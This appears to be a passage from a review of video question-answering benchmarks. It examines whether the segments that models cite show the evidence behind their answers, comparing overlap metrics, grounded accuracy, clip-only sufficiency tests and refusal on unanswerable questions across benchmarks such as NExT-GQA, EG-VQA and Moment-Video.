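ECA@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ] · ∏ 1[|Fᵢ ∩ I| ≥ k], for all I in Gᵢ

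Cov@2 is the share of questions for which the model decoded at least two frames from *every* required interval. ECA@2, the evidence-covered accuracy, is the share for which it did so and answered correctly. A model that decoded ten frames of the hunter, ten of the woman and one of the frogs would count towards Cov@1 but not Cov@2.

The next table shows results for Gemini-3-Flash given evenly spaced frames and for two agents that use the same model but choose which parts of the video to inspect. TRACE is Liu and colleagues' own agent.

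| System | Frames per question | Correct | Correct, with every interval seen at least once | Correct, with every interval seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64 | 43.8% | 36.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 128 | 57.5% | 56.0% | 40.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 256 | 56.7% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| AVP | 101 | 59.0% | 58.2% | 39.7% |
| TRACE | 99 | 63.5% | 63.0% | 50.7% |

At 64 frames, Gemini-3-Flash answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, but only 15.5% were both answered correctly and had at least two frames in every interval. The other 28 points weren't all guesses. Most came from questions with at least one frame in every interval, and only 7 points came from questions where an interval had no frames.

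Frame spacing explains much of the difference. The video with the hunter lasts at least 598 seconds, so 64 evenly spaced frames are more than nine seconds apart, and a six-second scene can't contain two of them. The model will therefore fail at k = 2 on this question, even though one frame may be enough to recognise a hunter or two frogs.

The model was also hardly more accurate on questions where it had two frames in every interval. Dividing the scores gives 45% on those questions and 43% on the others. The evidence may still have helped, because the two groups contain different mixes of questions. Questions about order have shorter intervals, which are less likely to contain two frames, but the model got more of them right than counting questions (49.7% against 38.0% at 64 frames).

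Going from 64 to 256 frames gave the model nearly all the evidence, raising Cov@2 from 34.3% to 95.5%, but its accuracy on counts stayed between 38% and 40%.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the answers depended on the marked intervals. They took the 304 questions that TRACE had answered correctly with at least two frames in every interval, and replaced the frames of one required interval with neighbouring frames from outside the evidence. The answer changed in 78.0% of cases, compared with 6.9% when they hid the same number of frames elsewhere in the video.

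This is strong evidence that most of the intervals mattered, at least to this agent on the questions it got right. The 22% of answers that didn't change are harder to interpret, because the hidden interval may have been unnecessary or the agent may have guessed. The leave-one-out check only ensures that at least two of the four options remain possible without an interval, and a guess between two options is right half the time.

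The annotations depend on the judgement of four of the paper's authors. Their boundaries had a mean IoU of 0.83, which is high compared with the annotator studies described earlier, perhaps because they were adjusting the same proposed intervals instead of marking their own. Liu and colleagues don't claim that an evidence set is the smallest possible. For counts, missing an occurrence would be a more serious error than including an extra interval, and the checks they describe don't include a separate search of each video for occurrences that the captions missed.

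As with IoU, a citation can also score well on Cov@2 without showing the decisive moment. If that moment comes at the end of an interval, as in the label-switch example, two frames from the start are enough to satisfy the measure.

The main limitation for reviewers is that VES-Bench scores the frames a model decodes, not the segments it cites. A model that decodes 256 frames covers nearly every interval without showing the reviewer where to look. A simple adaptation would score the cited segments instead and require them to contain every decisive moment. The benchmark would also have to limit viewing time, since citing the whole video would always pass. With a one-minute limit, the 49-second citation for the three-scene question would pass, as would the three-second one if one second of each scene is enough. The citation that leaves out the frogs and the one that runs for almost nine minutes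 would fail.

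## Benchmarks that score the answer and the segment together

VES-Bench combines the answer with the frames that a model saw, but a reviewer receives the segment that the model cites. Other benchmarks combine the answer with that segment. The model gets an unaltered video and a question, and returns an answer and a supporting segment. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

| Answer | Segment | What may have happened |
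|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the annotation | The model found the evidence, or was lucky with one of the two |
| Right | Doesn't match | The model guessed the answer, gave the wrong times, or cited good evidence that the annotator didn't mark |
| Wrong | Matches | The model found the right place and misread it, or was lucky with the times |
| Wrong | Doesn't match | The model missed the event |

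These benchmarks can count how often right and wrong answers come with matching or mismatched segments, but the counts don't show why. Nobody watches the cited segment on its own, so even a right answer with a matching segment doesn't show that the segment is sufficient evidence for the answer.

### Right answers with the wrong seconds

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced NExT-GQA, which adds annotated spans to an existing set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. NExT-GQA keeps questions about causes and the order of events but leaves out descriptive ones such as "where is this?", because their answers are often visible almost throughout the video.

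Thirty undergraduates worked for about two months to produce 10,531 spans for 8,911 questions. At least two people marked each question, and a further check refined their two spans into the final one. The annotators marked the part of the video that was key to finding the right answer, so these spans were meant as evidence, unlike the activity times in Charades-STA.

Xiao and colleagues count a segment as correct if its IoP is at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the segment lies inside the annotated span. They argue that any frame or moment that shows the answer is valid evidence, and that a model needn't return all the matching footage. A reviewer would probably agree, since two seconds of footage may be enough. A two-second clip from inside a seven-second span has an IoP of 1 but an IoU of only 0.29.

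However, this only works if every part of the span shows the answer. One of their examples is the question "why did the baby cry?", and the answer is that the baby fell. Suppose the fall lasts from 10 to 11 seconds, the crying continues until 17, and the annotator marks 10 to 17. A clip from 12 to 17 has an IoP of 1 and an IoU of 0.71, but it doesn't show the fall. A clip from 8 to 11 shows the fall but fails, because two of its three seconds come before the span.

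The rule is also lenient for the questions, about a tenth of the total, that have several spans. Only the span that overlaps most with the model's segment counts, so a citation that shows one of two required moments can pass.

The main score, grounded accuracy, is the share of all questions that get both a right answer and a passing segment. FrozenBiLM, the best of the existing models at answering, got 69.1% of the questions right but had a grounded accuracy of only 15.8%. People who tried a tenth of the test set got 93.3% right and had a grounded accuracy of 82.1%. So 23% of FrozenBiLM's right answers came with a passing segment, compared with 88% of people's.

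The results also include the share of segments that pass regardless of the answer, so readers can calculate the share of each of the four outcomes by subtraction. The next table adds GroundFormer, the 2026 system from Seo's group.

| Outcome | FrozenBiLM | GroundFormer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, matching segment | 15.8% | 21.5% | 82.1% |
| Right answer, other segment | 53.3% | 40.2% | 11.2% |
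| Wrong answer, matching segment | 6.3% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answer, other segment | 24.6% | 26.1% | 2.6% |

FrozenBiLM was right on 71.5% of the questions where its segment matched and on 68.4% of those where it didn't. If its answers and segments were independent, both would be right on 0.691 × 0.221, or 15.3%, of the questions, and the actual figure is 15.8%. A right answer from FrozenBiLM is therefore almost no evidence that its segment is right. The same is true of GroundFormer, which would get both right on 20.8% of the questions if they were independent and actually does so on 21.5%.

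Many of FrozenBiLM's right answers probably didn't require the video. When Xiao and colleagues trained the language part of the model alone, it still answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

These models returned only an answer and cited no segment, so Xiao and colleagues built one around the frame with the highest attention value, a measure of how much weight the model gave each frame. They chose the cut-off that gave the best grounded accuracy, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the low score. But attention may be a poor guide to what a model would cite if asked.

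On 11.2% of the questions, people answered correctly but marked a segment that failed. Some may have marked the wrong moment, but others may have included more context or chosen a different moment that also showed the answer. A model that gives good evidence would presumably fail some questions for the same reasons. Those reasons can't explain much of FrozenBiLM's 53.3%, though.

IoU would have been a poor replacement for IoP here. One baseline in the paper picks answers at random and most likely cites the entire video. Its IoP and IoU scores are identical, which happens when every cited segment contains the whole annotated span. Its mean IoU is 21.1%, higher than FrozenBiLM's 7.1% and GroundFormer's 17.5%, but it passes the IoP threshold on only 8.7% of the questions.

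### Later results on NExT-GQA

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, their own system had the highest grounded accuracy, at 35.0%, and answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. That grounded accuracy is far below the 82.1% that people reached, though the system uses GPT-4o and newer models may do better.

Better frame selection improved the segments much more than the answers, so scoring only the answers would have shown little of the gain. With eight evenly spaced frames, GPT-4o answered 77.9% of the questions correctly and had a grounded accuracy of 30.5%. With eight frames that Lee's system chose to match the question and the expected action, it answered 78.7% correctly and its grounded accuracy rose to 38.5%.

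The drop from 38.5% to 35.0% comes from the system's last step, which widens each segment to cover the whole action. Lee and colleagues also propose a grounded accuracy that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 instead of an IoP of at least 0.5. Widening raises that score from 24.5% to 32.0%. The answers are the same with and without widening, so which version scores higher depends only on the overlap measure.

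Comparing grounded accuracy between papers is also risky. *EG-VQA* reports that its model, EG-Reasoner, also answers 78.7% of the NExT-GQA questions correctly but has a grounded accuracy of 23.3%. Its mean IoU is 32.6%, well above the 25.5% of Lee's system, so more of its segments should pass. The two papers may be counting matches differently.

### Matching events by time and meaning

EG-VQA, the benchmark that the paper introduces, requires a model to write an open-ended answer instead of choosing among options, and to describe each segment it cites. The videos come from three datasets that already included times and descriptions for events, and annotators corrected those times and descriptions. GPT-4o then wrote the questions and answers and selected the supporting events. Two other models screened the questions, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. In an audit of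 1,000 questions, people accepted 93.2% unchanged, made small corrections to 2.4% and removed 4.4%. The questions outside the audit presumably contain faults at a similar rate.

The average evidence segment lasts 34.4 seconds, because the spans mark whole events, as in Charades-STA.

The evidence score, EG-F1, compares the model's events with the annotated ones. A cited event and an annotated event can match only if

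IoU ≥ α and similarity ≥ β

The similarity comes from a language model that turns each description into a list of numbers. It's close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same. Each event can belong to only one match, and the program picks the pairing with the highest total of IoU × similarity. If the model cites p events, the annotation has g events and M pairs match, precision is M/p, recall is M/g, and

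EG-F1 = 2M / (p + g)

The benchmark uses three pairs of thresholds (α, β), which are (0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75), and averages the results.

The Grounded Answer Score (GAS) combines this with the answer. An answer earns a = 1 if it's right, 0.5 if it's partly right and 0 if it's wrong. The evidence earns a score s without any thresholds:

s = 2 Σ (IoU × similarity) / (p + g), summed over the paired events

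GAS is the average of a × s over all questions, times 100. A wrong answer earns nothing however good its evidence is.

For example, suppose the question is how the package got its new address. The annotation has two events, "the worker switches the label" from 100 to 130 seconds and "the worker puts the package on the outgoing shelf" from 150 to 160. The model answers correctly and cites these events:

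| Cited time | Model's description | IoU | Similarity (assumed) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102–130 s | The worker tapes the box shut | 0.93 | 0.40 | No |
| 150–162 s | The worker places the package on a shelf | 0.83 | 0.90 | Yes |

A score based on time alone would be perfect at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But the first description is about the wrong action, so EG-F1 is 2 × 1/(2 + 2), or 0.5, at all three pairs of thresholds. The evidence score s is 0.56, so the question adds 0.56 to the sum used to compute GAS if the answer is fully right, or 0.28 if it is only partly right.

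The lower score is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether the model understood what it cited. But the label switch happens between 128 and 129 seconds, so a reviewer who watches the first clip would see it and could ignore the bad description.

The opposite error gets full credit. If the model cites seconds 100 to 126 and writes "the worker switches the label", the IoU is 0.87 and the similarity is 1, but the clip doesn't show the switch. The description might even mislead the reviewer into trusting the clip.

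These are some of the results, in percent except for GAS. Answers include half credit for partly right ones.

| | Answers | F1 by time alone, IoU ≥ 0.3 | EG-F1 at (0.3, 0.5) | EG-F1 at (0.3, 0.75) | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (200 questions) | 71.0 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 47.7 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 41.9 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
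| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 15.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model, score less than a point apart on answers, but Luna's EG-F1 at the loosest thresholds is three times GPT-4o's. A team that compared only their answer scores would miss a large difference in the evidence reviewers receive. EG-Reasoner has the best evidence scores, which is less surprising because its training rewarded matching the same kind of annotation.

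The stricter threshold for meaning seems to measure wording more than understanding. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, with the time threshold unchanged, lowers people's score from 84.6% to 47.7%. It seems unlikely that people misunderstood so many of the events they had located, so the models' low scores at 0.75 are hard to interpret too.

GAS looks low even for people because it multiplies three numbers that are rarely all close to 1. Dividing GAS by the answer score gives the average s on questions with credited answers, which is easier to interpret. That average is 0.48 for people, 0.15 for Luna and 0.05 for GPT-4o.

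Open-ended questions are also harder to answer without the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 28.0% with the video and 4.4% from the question alone, so most of its right answers probably drew on the video, even though its evidence rarely matches the annotation. The model may have used the right footage and reported the wrong times, or worked from a general impression of the scene. Either way, the reviewer gets a true claim with a citation that doesn't help to check it.

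### Choosing a segment instead of writing one

In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the model candidate segments to choose from, so its score does not depend on an overlap threshold. To build their benchmark, ST-Evidence, they took existing questions and used a model to remove those whose evidence was a single frame or the entire video. Annotators then saw the video, the question and the right answer. They marked all the critical segments, outlined the objects that served as evidence, and dropped ambiguous questions. PhD-level researchers reviewed every annotation and sent poor ones back.

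The multiple-choice version has 1,298 questions about 348 videos. After choosing an answer, the model gets four sets of start and end times and must pick the one that best supports the answer. A separate task asks it to pick the right object from four outlined regions in a frame. Some of the results:

| Model | Right answer | Right segment | Right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
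| OpenAI o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.7% | 27.1% | 46.2% |

OpenAI o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash answer about equally well, but o3 picks the right segment 28 percentage points less often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers three quarters of the questions correctly but picks the right segment hardly more often than chance.

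Wang and colleagues score the answer and the segment separately, so their results give only a range for how often o3 gets one right and the other wrong. If o3 answered correctly whenever it picked the right segment, it would pair a right answer with a wrong segment on 30.5% of the questions. If right answers and right segments coincided as rarely as possible, that share would be 49.3%. The share with a right segment and a wrong answer would be zero in the first case and 18.8% in the second.

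Failures on even a third of the questions would be a serious problem for a reviewer, but o3's weakness may be partly with timestamps. It picks the right object 84.3% of the time, which suggests that it often identifies what to look for but has trouble linking it to a start and end time. In the other version of the benchmark, where models write their own times, o3 scores slightly higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash (a mean IoU of 30.6% versus 27.2%), although that version uses questions from other datasets.

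The multiple-choice format avoids disputes over a second or two at the boundary, but it makes the test too easy on the point that matters most in the label example. A model wrote the three wrong candidates and was told to make them plausible while minimizing their overlap with the annotated segments. A clip that stops two seconds before the switch overlaps too much to be one of them. The model being tested can therefore pick the right segment every time without being able to tell a sufficient clip from one that just misses the decisive moment.

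### The same segment for every question

Joint scores judge each question by itself, so a model can cite the same stretch of a video every time and still match some of the annotations. Seo and colleagues test for this with *pairwise IoU*, which needs at least two questions about the same video. It takes every pair of questions whose annotated spans have an IoU of at most 0.5 and averages the IoU between the two segments that the model cites:

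pairwise IoU = average of IoU(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) over these pairs

Suppose three questions concern different moments and a model cites 10 to 20 seconds for two of them and 12 to 20 seconds for the third. The three pairs of cited segments have IoUs of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the mean pairwise IoU is 0.87. The older systems NG+ and CRA-GQA have about the same pairwise IoU on NExT-GQA, while GroundFormer's is much closer to that of the annotated spans.

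The result doesn't depend on a few unusual videos. Of the 990 test videos, 959 have at least two questions, and the average is 5.6. Both older systems stay above 83% whether a video has two questions or more than six.

A model could lower its pairwise IoU by citing random segments, so Seo and colleagues also check whether the model's segments overlap more for questions whose annotated spans overlap more. The correlation is almost zero for NG+ (0.005) and CRA-GQA (0.006). GroundFormer's is better but still weak (0.121).

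Grounded accuracy, like mean IoU, shows little of the difference between these systems. CRA-GQA's better version scores 18.8%, not far below GroundFormer's 21.5%, which means that many of the cases where it gets both the answer and the segment right must be coincidences.

Seo and colleagues blame the design of the older systems, which process the video without the question, then add the question as a single item next to all the frames and average everything together. GroundFormer uses the question to shape its representation of each frame before it looks for a segment. Adding this step to a simpler version lowered pairwise IoU from 57.4% to 43.5% and raised grounded accuracy from 14.8% to 18.6%.

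The systems in this test are small and learned from questions and answers without annotated spans, so the results don't apply to general multimodal models. But those models can behave similarly. When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in their system with smaller Qwen models and asked for the numbers of the frames that supported the answer, the models often gave the same frame numbers, such as "4, 5", regardless of the video. Lee and colleagues suspect that this output format was unfamiliar to the models.

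## Experiments that show only the cited segment

Joint scores compare a cited segment with an annotation. In the clip-only test, a viewer instead judges whether the claim is true from the segment alone. Viewers, and especially models, often reach the right verdict without the evidence, which makes an insufficient segment look sufficient.

### Running the test

Suppose a model has made 100 claims about videos and cited a segment for each. An experimenter would:

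1. cut out the cited segments and join them in order, with their original times on screen;
2. withhold the rest of the video, along with the model's reasoning and its description of the segment;
3. show a viewer each claim with its segment and ask for "true", "false" or "can't tell";
4. collect verdicts on the same claims from the full video, and from no video at all.

The times let the viewer judge order and duration. The description must be removed because a viewer who has just read "the worker switches the label" may see a switch where the worker only smooths down the old one. If one person gives all three verdicts on a claim, they must see the full video last, because remembering it would influence their other verdicts.

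The experiment has to include some false claims. If 80 of 100 claims are true, a viewer who trusts the model and always answers "true" scores 80% without watching any of the segments. Pairing every claim with one that contradicts it lowers that score to 50%.

Counting "can't tell" separately from wrong verdicts also helps. A reviewer who can't tell spends more time going back to the video, but one who reaches a wrong verdict lets an error through.

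Watching the full videos for comparison takes most of the time. At the average lengths in CG-Bench, 100 segments take about 33 minutes to watch and 100 full videos take 47 hours. Using a benchmark with checked answers avoids most of this viewing. A hundred claims are enough to estimate the share of sufficient segments to within about ten percentage points.

The HERBench trial described earlier was similar to this design, but it used evidence frames from the benchmark's annotations, and a model's citations may be much worse.

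### Scoring by confidence

When the viewer is a model that reports probabilities, the comparison can be finer. Let p be its confidence in the answer that it gives after seeing the whole video. Then

sufficiency difference = p(whole video) − p(segment alone)

comprehensiveness difference = p(whole video) − p(video without the segment)

Research on explaining text classifiers uses the same two differences, but removes words instead of seconds of video. A good citation has a small sufficiency difference, because the model's confidence is almost as high with the segment alone as with the full video. It usually also has a large comprehensiveness difference, because the model's confidence is much lower without the segment.

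Take the package that the worker handles from 100 to 130 seconds, with the label switch between 128 and 129. The confidences below are invented:

| Cited segment | IoU | Whole video | Segment alone | Without the segment | Sufficiency difference | Comprehensiveness difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–126 s | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 127–130 s | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

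The three-second segment does better on both differences, though IoU ranks it far below the other segment. However, the differences only compare the model's outputs with each other, and a reviewer also needs the verdict to be correct. If the model misreads the whole video and the segment in the same way, the sufficiency difference is zero and the citation looks perfect.

### Datasets that test their own evidence

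Some benchmark designers use a clip-only test to screen their annotations. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (Cui, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamRecall, a benchmark in which a model receives a video as it unfolds and answers questions about earlier events. For example, when a cook reaches for a knife, the question may be what that knife touched before. The benchmark has 4,983 questions about 462 videos, with an average of three evidence segments per question.

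Models wrote the questions, the answers and the lists of evidence. Before people reviewed a question, another model had to answer it from the evidence segments alone. The program widened each segment slightly and merged any that then overlapped. A question went forward only if the answer from the clips agreed with the proposed one, under rules that depended on the kind of answer:

- For order, the whole sequence had to match.
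- For a count, the number had to be the same.
- For a duration, the result had to fall within a set tolerance. The model first wrote a caption with times for every clip, then calculated from the captions.
- For objects, places and states, the key facts had to agree, though the wording could differ.

The duration rule is sensible. If an oven goes on at 10 minutes and off at 50, two short clips with timestamps are enough to show that 40 minutes passed between them.

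Widening makes the check easier to pass, because the model can approve an interval based on footage outside it. If an annotated interval stopped at 127.5 seconds and the program added two seconds on each side, the model would see the label switch and approve the interval, even though the original misses it. The later human review could catch this error, since annotators corrected the boundaries and kept a question only if every segment contributed to the answer and the segments together were enough to answer it without the rest of the video.

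Counts need that review too. The proposed number and the clips come from the same captions, so if the captions miss a fourth packing, the three clips will match the wrong answer of three. Cui and colleagues had annotators work out the answer from the source video before looking at the proposed one, which is a much better safeguard than checking the clips again.

In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to scientific articles. They collected 1,623 questions, each of which must be answerable "solely and completely" from marked regions of the page. They also propose an evaluation protocol, "Grounding-Crop-then-Answer", that separates finding the evidence from reasoning about it.

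Their rule for drawing a region would also suit video. A region must contain everything needed to interpret it and nothing more, so a table keeps its title and notes. A clip of the packing table would likewise keep the second or two that shows which package the worker is relabelling. Annotators marked the regions before anybody wrote a question, so they could not tailor a boundary to an answer. That order is harder to follow in video, because which second is decisive depends on what somebody later claims.

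### An audit of what the frames showed

A model usually receives a video as a series of still frames, so a short event can fall between two of them. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people check whether the frames that models received contained the evidence. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, each about a different video, and the answers depend on brief events such as a hit in a volleyball match or a click on a screen. Some videos are AI-generated and contain faults, such as a basketball that comes to rest on the floor and then bounces up again.

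Annotators marked every event needed to answer each of 300 questions, for a total of 609 events. The median event lasts 0.54 seconds. Of all the events, 87.7% last at most one second and 97.9% last at most two. Half of the questions need two or more events.

Two annotators then looked at the frames each model had received, together with the question and the correct answer. They rated the evidence as *full* if the frames were enough to answer the question, *partial* if the frames showed only some of the necessary evidence, and *absent* if they showed none. The last three columns give the number of questions in each group and the share the model answered correctly.

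| Model | Frames per second | Events visible | Full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 41.7% | 65: 38.5% | 110: 11.8% | 125: 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 90.0% | 253: 35.6% | 31: 12.9% | 16: 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 44.3% | 69: 34.8% | 114: 22.8% | 117: 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 97.4% | 291: 27.8% | 7: 14.3% | 2: 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 44.3% | 69: 31.9% | 114: 23.7% | 117: 21.4% |
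| Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 97.4% | 291: 31.6% | 7: 0% | 2: 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 44.3% | 69: 29.0% | 114: 14.0% | 117: 21.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 | 94.3% | 278: 25.5% | 17: 17.6% | 5: 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 1 | 44.3% | 69: 30.4% | 114: 18.4% | 117: 20.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8 | 94.3% | 278: 21.2% | 17: 11.8% | 5: 20.0% |

(These are the highest rates at which the models received frames. Long videos exceeded a limit on the total number, so their frames were further apart.)

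The audit can test the clip-only method with a model as the viewer if we call a set of frames sufficient whenever GPT-5.4 answers correctly from it. At one frame per second, GPT-5.4 answered 67 questions correctly, but only 25 of those questions had full evidence in their frames. The method would have wrongly passed the other 42 sets, including 29 with none of the necessary evidence, and wrongly failed 40 of the 65 sets with full evidence.

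GPT-5.4's overall accuracy is not a reliable estimate of how often the evidence was sufficient. At one frame per second, it answered 22.3% of the questions correctly and 21.7% had full evidence, but the close match is a coincidence. At eight frames per second, the share with full evidence rises to 84.3%, while accuracy rises only to 32.7%.

GPT-5.4 did worse with partial evidence than with none. This may be because a model that sees two of four hits will answer "two", while a model that sees none has to guess and is sometimes right. But this explanation is speculative, because the groups contain different questions and Qwen3.6-27B shows the opposite pattern.

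The audit is also biased because the annotators knew the correct answer and therefore what to look for. A reviewer without the answer might find some of the "full" sets less convincing. People who watched the entire videos without the answers got 84.3% right, but only 66.7% on the AI-generated ones. Viewers in a clip-only test on generated video are therefore likely to get some answers wrong, even with perfect citations.

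### Why a hit inside the event is not enough

Liu and colleagues first checked automatically whether any frame fell inside each annotated event. They added the human review because a frame can fall inside the event and still not be enough to answer the question. It may be blurred, or it may show a ball in the air without showing which way the ball is moving. If the question is how many hits there were, a frame of one hit doesn't show the others. Another question asks for the sequence of colours in a video of a missile. The sequence is green, yellow, orange, then red, so a frame of the yellow stage falls inside the event but doesn't show the order.

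A cited clip has the same weakness, but in a milder form, because it contains all the frames between its start and end and so can show movement. But a clip that overlaps a half-second event by only a tenth of a second also counts as a hit, and it may show no more of the event than a single frame would.

A clip can also be good evidence without showing the event itself. In a gameplay video, a character throws three projectiles, and an ammunition counter drops from 30 to 27. A viewer who misses the throw can still use the counter to work out how many were thrown. The benchmark masks the counter so that the question depends on the throw, but a clip of the unmasked counter would have been good evidence for a reviewer.

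### Matched events and right answers

In a separate experiment on the same 300 questions, three models had to give the start and end times of every event that supported their answer. A predicted event counted as a match if its IoU with an annotated event was at least 0.5, and each event could match only once. The researchers then looked up whether the model had answered the question correctly in an earlier run.

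| Model | Questions with every event matched | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 44.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 12 | 33.3% | 20.5% |

Accuracy here is 13 to 16 points higher when the segments overlap. But the groups are very small, and with 27 questions, chance alone can easily move accuracy by ten points. The matched questions are probably also easier, because matching every event is easier when there is only one, and models do worst on this benchmark at counting several events.

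Even if the link is real, a match is weak evidence of whether a single answer is correct. More than half of the matched questions had wrong answers, and Qwen3.6-27B gave 82 of its 94 correct answers without matching every event.

The match rates are low partly because IoU is strict for short events. At eight frames per second, a prediction that gets the length of a 0.54-second event right but places it two frames early does not count as a match.

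### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

A good judge of sufficiency has to say "can't tell" when the clip doesn't settle the claim. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* with ClueProbe, a set of 1,721 questions about 598 short, silent videos of everyday activities. They count CG-Bench among the benchmarks that score whether an answer is based on the right segments, but object that such benchmarks treat every question as either answerable or not.

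ClueProbe sorts questions into three levels by how much the video reveals about the answer. 661 questions can be answered from the video. For another 429, the answer isn't visible but some clue narrows it down, and for the remaining 631, nothing in the video bears on the answer. Two annotators independently labelled 60 questions and agreed on 57.

The plain prompt requires a brief answer based only on the video. A second prompt allows a definite answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. The table shows results for six of the ten models, with refusals as a share of all questions at that level.

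| Model | Unanswerable, plain prompt | Unanswerable, plain prompt, no video | Unanswerable, refusal offered | Answerable, refusal offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 5.2% | 78.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 15.8% | 86.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.4% | 7.1% | 77.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 42.6% | 75.8% | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 23.3% | 32.6% | 0.2% |
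| LLaVA-Video-7B | 5.1% | 0.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% |

By default, even the best model answers more than half of the questions that can't be answered from the video. Oddly, GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, refuses far less often without the video, even though it then has no evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it refuses when it inspects a video and fails to find the answer, and that a lack of evidence alone doesn't trigger a refusal.

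Giving a model the option to refuse helps a great deal and hardly reduces the stronger models' performance on answerable questions. An experimenter who uses a model as the viewer should always include this option.

Tests with blank videos make models look more careful than they are. When GPT-6.1 Terra was not offered the option to refuse, it refused 73% of questions with a blank video, but only 40% of a set of questions where a real video lacked the answer. A bad citation is usually like the real video, because it shows the right table and the right worker but not the moment that answers the question.

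Clips that start too late or stop too early are especially hard for some models. In one ClueProbe video, a man is already sitting at a desk when the clip begins. Qwen3-VL-32B was asked what he did before that and described it, although the clip doesn't show it. Even when refusal was an option, InternVL3.5-8B refused only 13.6% of unanswerable questions about the time before or after the clip, compared with 56.0% of those about details too small or blurred to make out. GPT-6.1 Terra showed the opposite pattern, refusing 85.3% of the questions about missing time and 65.3% of those about unclear details.

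A model may be no stricter when it judges a written explanation instead of a video. In StreamRecall, a language model judges whether each answer follows from the evidence that the tested model cited correctly. For the six models that could look back over the whole video up to the question, the judge found that the answer followed in 94% to 97% of cases, but only 39% to 52% of their answers were correct. The accuracy figures may come from runs without written reasoning, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of more than 40 points suggests that the judge is lenient.

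Training can change how a model responds to questions that the video doesn't settle. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways. One used refusals as the target for all such questions, and the other used hedged guesses ("Probably X, because…") where there was a clue. They prefer the second because a refusal discards a useful clue. For judging sufficiency, however, both a refusal and a "probably" are correct warnings, because a segment is insufficient if the answer isn't visible in it.

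When both count as warnings, the model trained to refuse flags at least 92% of the questions with only a clue and 99% of the unanswerable ones, but also about 16% of the answerable ones. The model trained to guess flags about 79%, 96% and 9% of these groups, respectively. The model trained to refuse therefore lets fewer bad citations through but sends reviewers back to the video unnecessarily more often.

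### Keeping guesses out of the score

Let s be the share of segments that are sufficient, a the viewer's accuracy when a segment is sufficient, and g the accuracy when it isn't. Then

observed accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·g

and so

s = (observed accuracy − g) / (a − g)

Suppose a viewer judging true-or-false claims is always right when the cited segment is sufficient and guesses when it is not. The viewer's accuracy is then 1 on sufficient segments (a) and 0.5 on the others (g), so an observed accuracy of 70% means that only 40% of the segments are sufficient. If the viewer sometimes errs even when the segment is sufficient, a also has to be measured, using segments that people have already found sufficient.

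The usual way to estimate g is to ask the questions without any video. This measures how often models can answer from common sense or the question's wording. On ClueProbe's answerable questions, models got 24% to 42% right with no video. But the estimate can be too low, because a clip without the decisive moment still shows the scene, which helps a model guess. In Moment-Video, Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 8.0% of all questions from the text alone, and 21.4% of those where its frames contained none of the necessary evidence. Part of this gap may come from differences between the two sets of questions.

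A better control is a clip of the same length from elsewhere in the same video, checked to make sure it doesn't show the evidence. The choice of control matters even more when the viewer may refuse to answer. On ClueProbe, the three open-source models given this test refused every unanswerable question when they had no video and the prompt offered a refusal. Their guessing rate on those questions therefore looks like zero, although they often guess when shown a clip.

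The question format also matters, because multiple-choice options help a model that guesses. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model chooses it under several orders of the options. A model guessing randomly among four options has a 25% chance of being right under one order and about a 0.4% chance of being right under all four orders tested.

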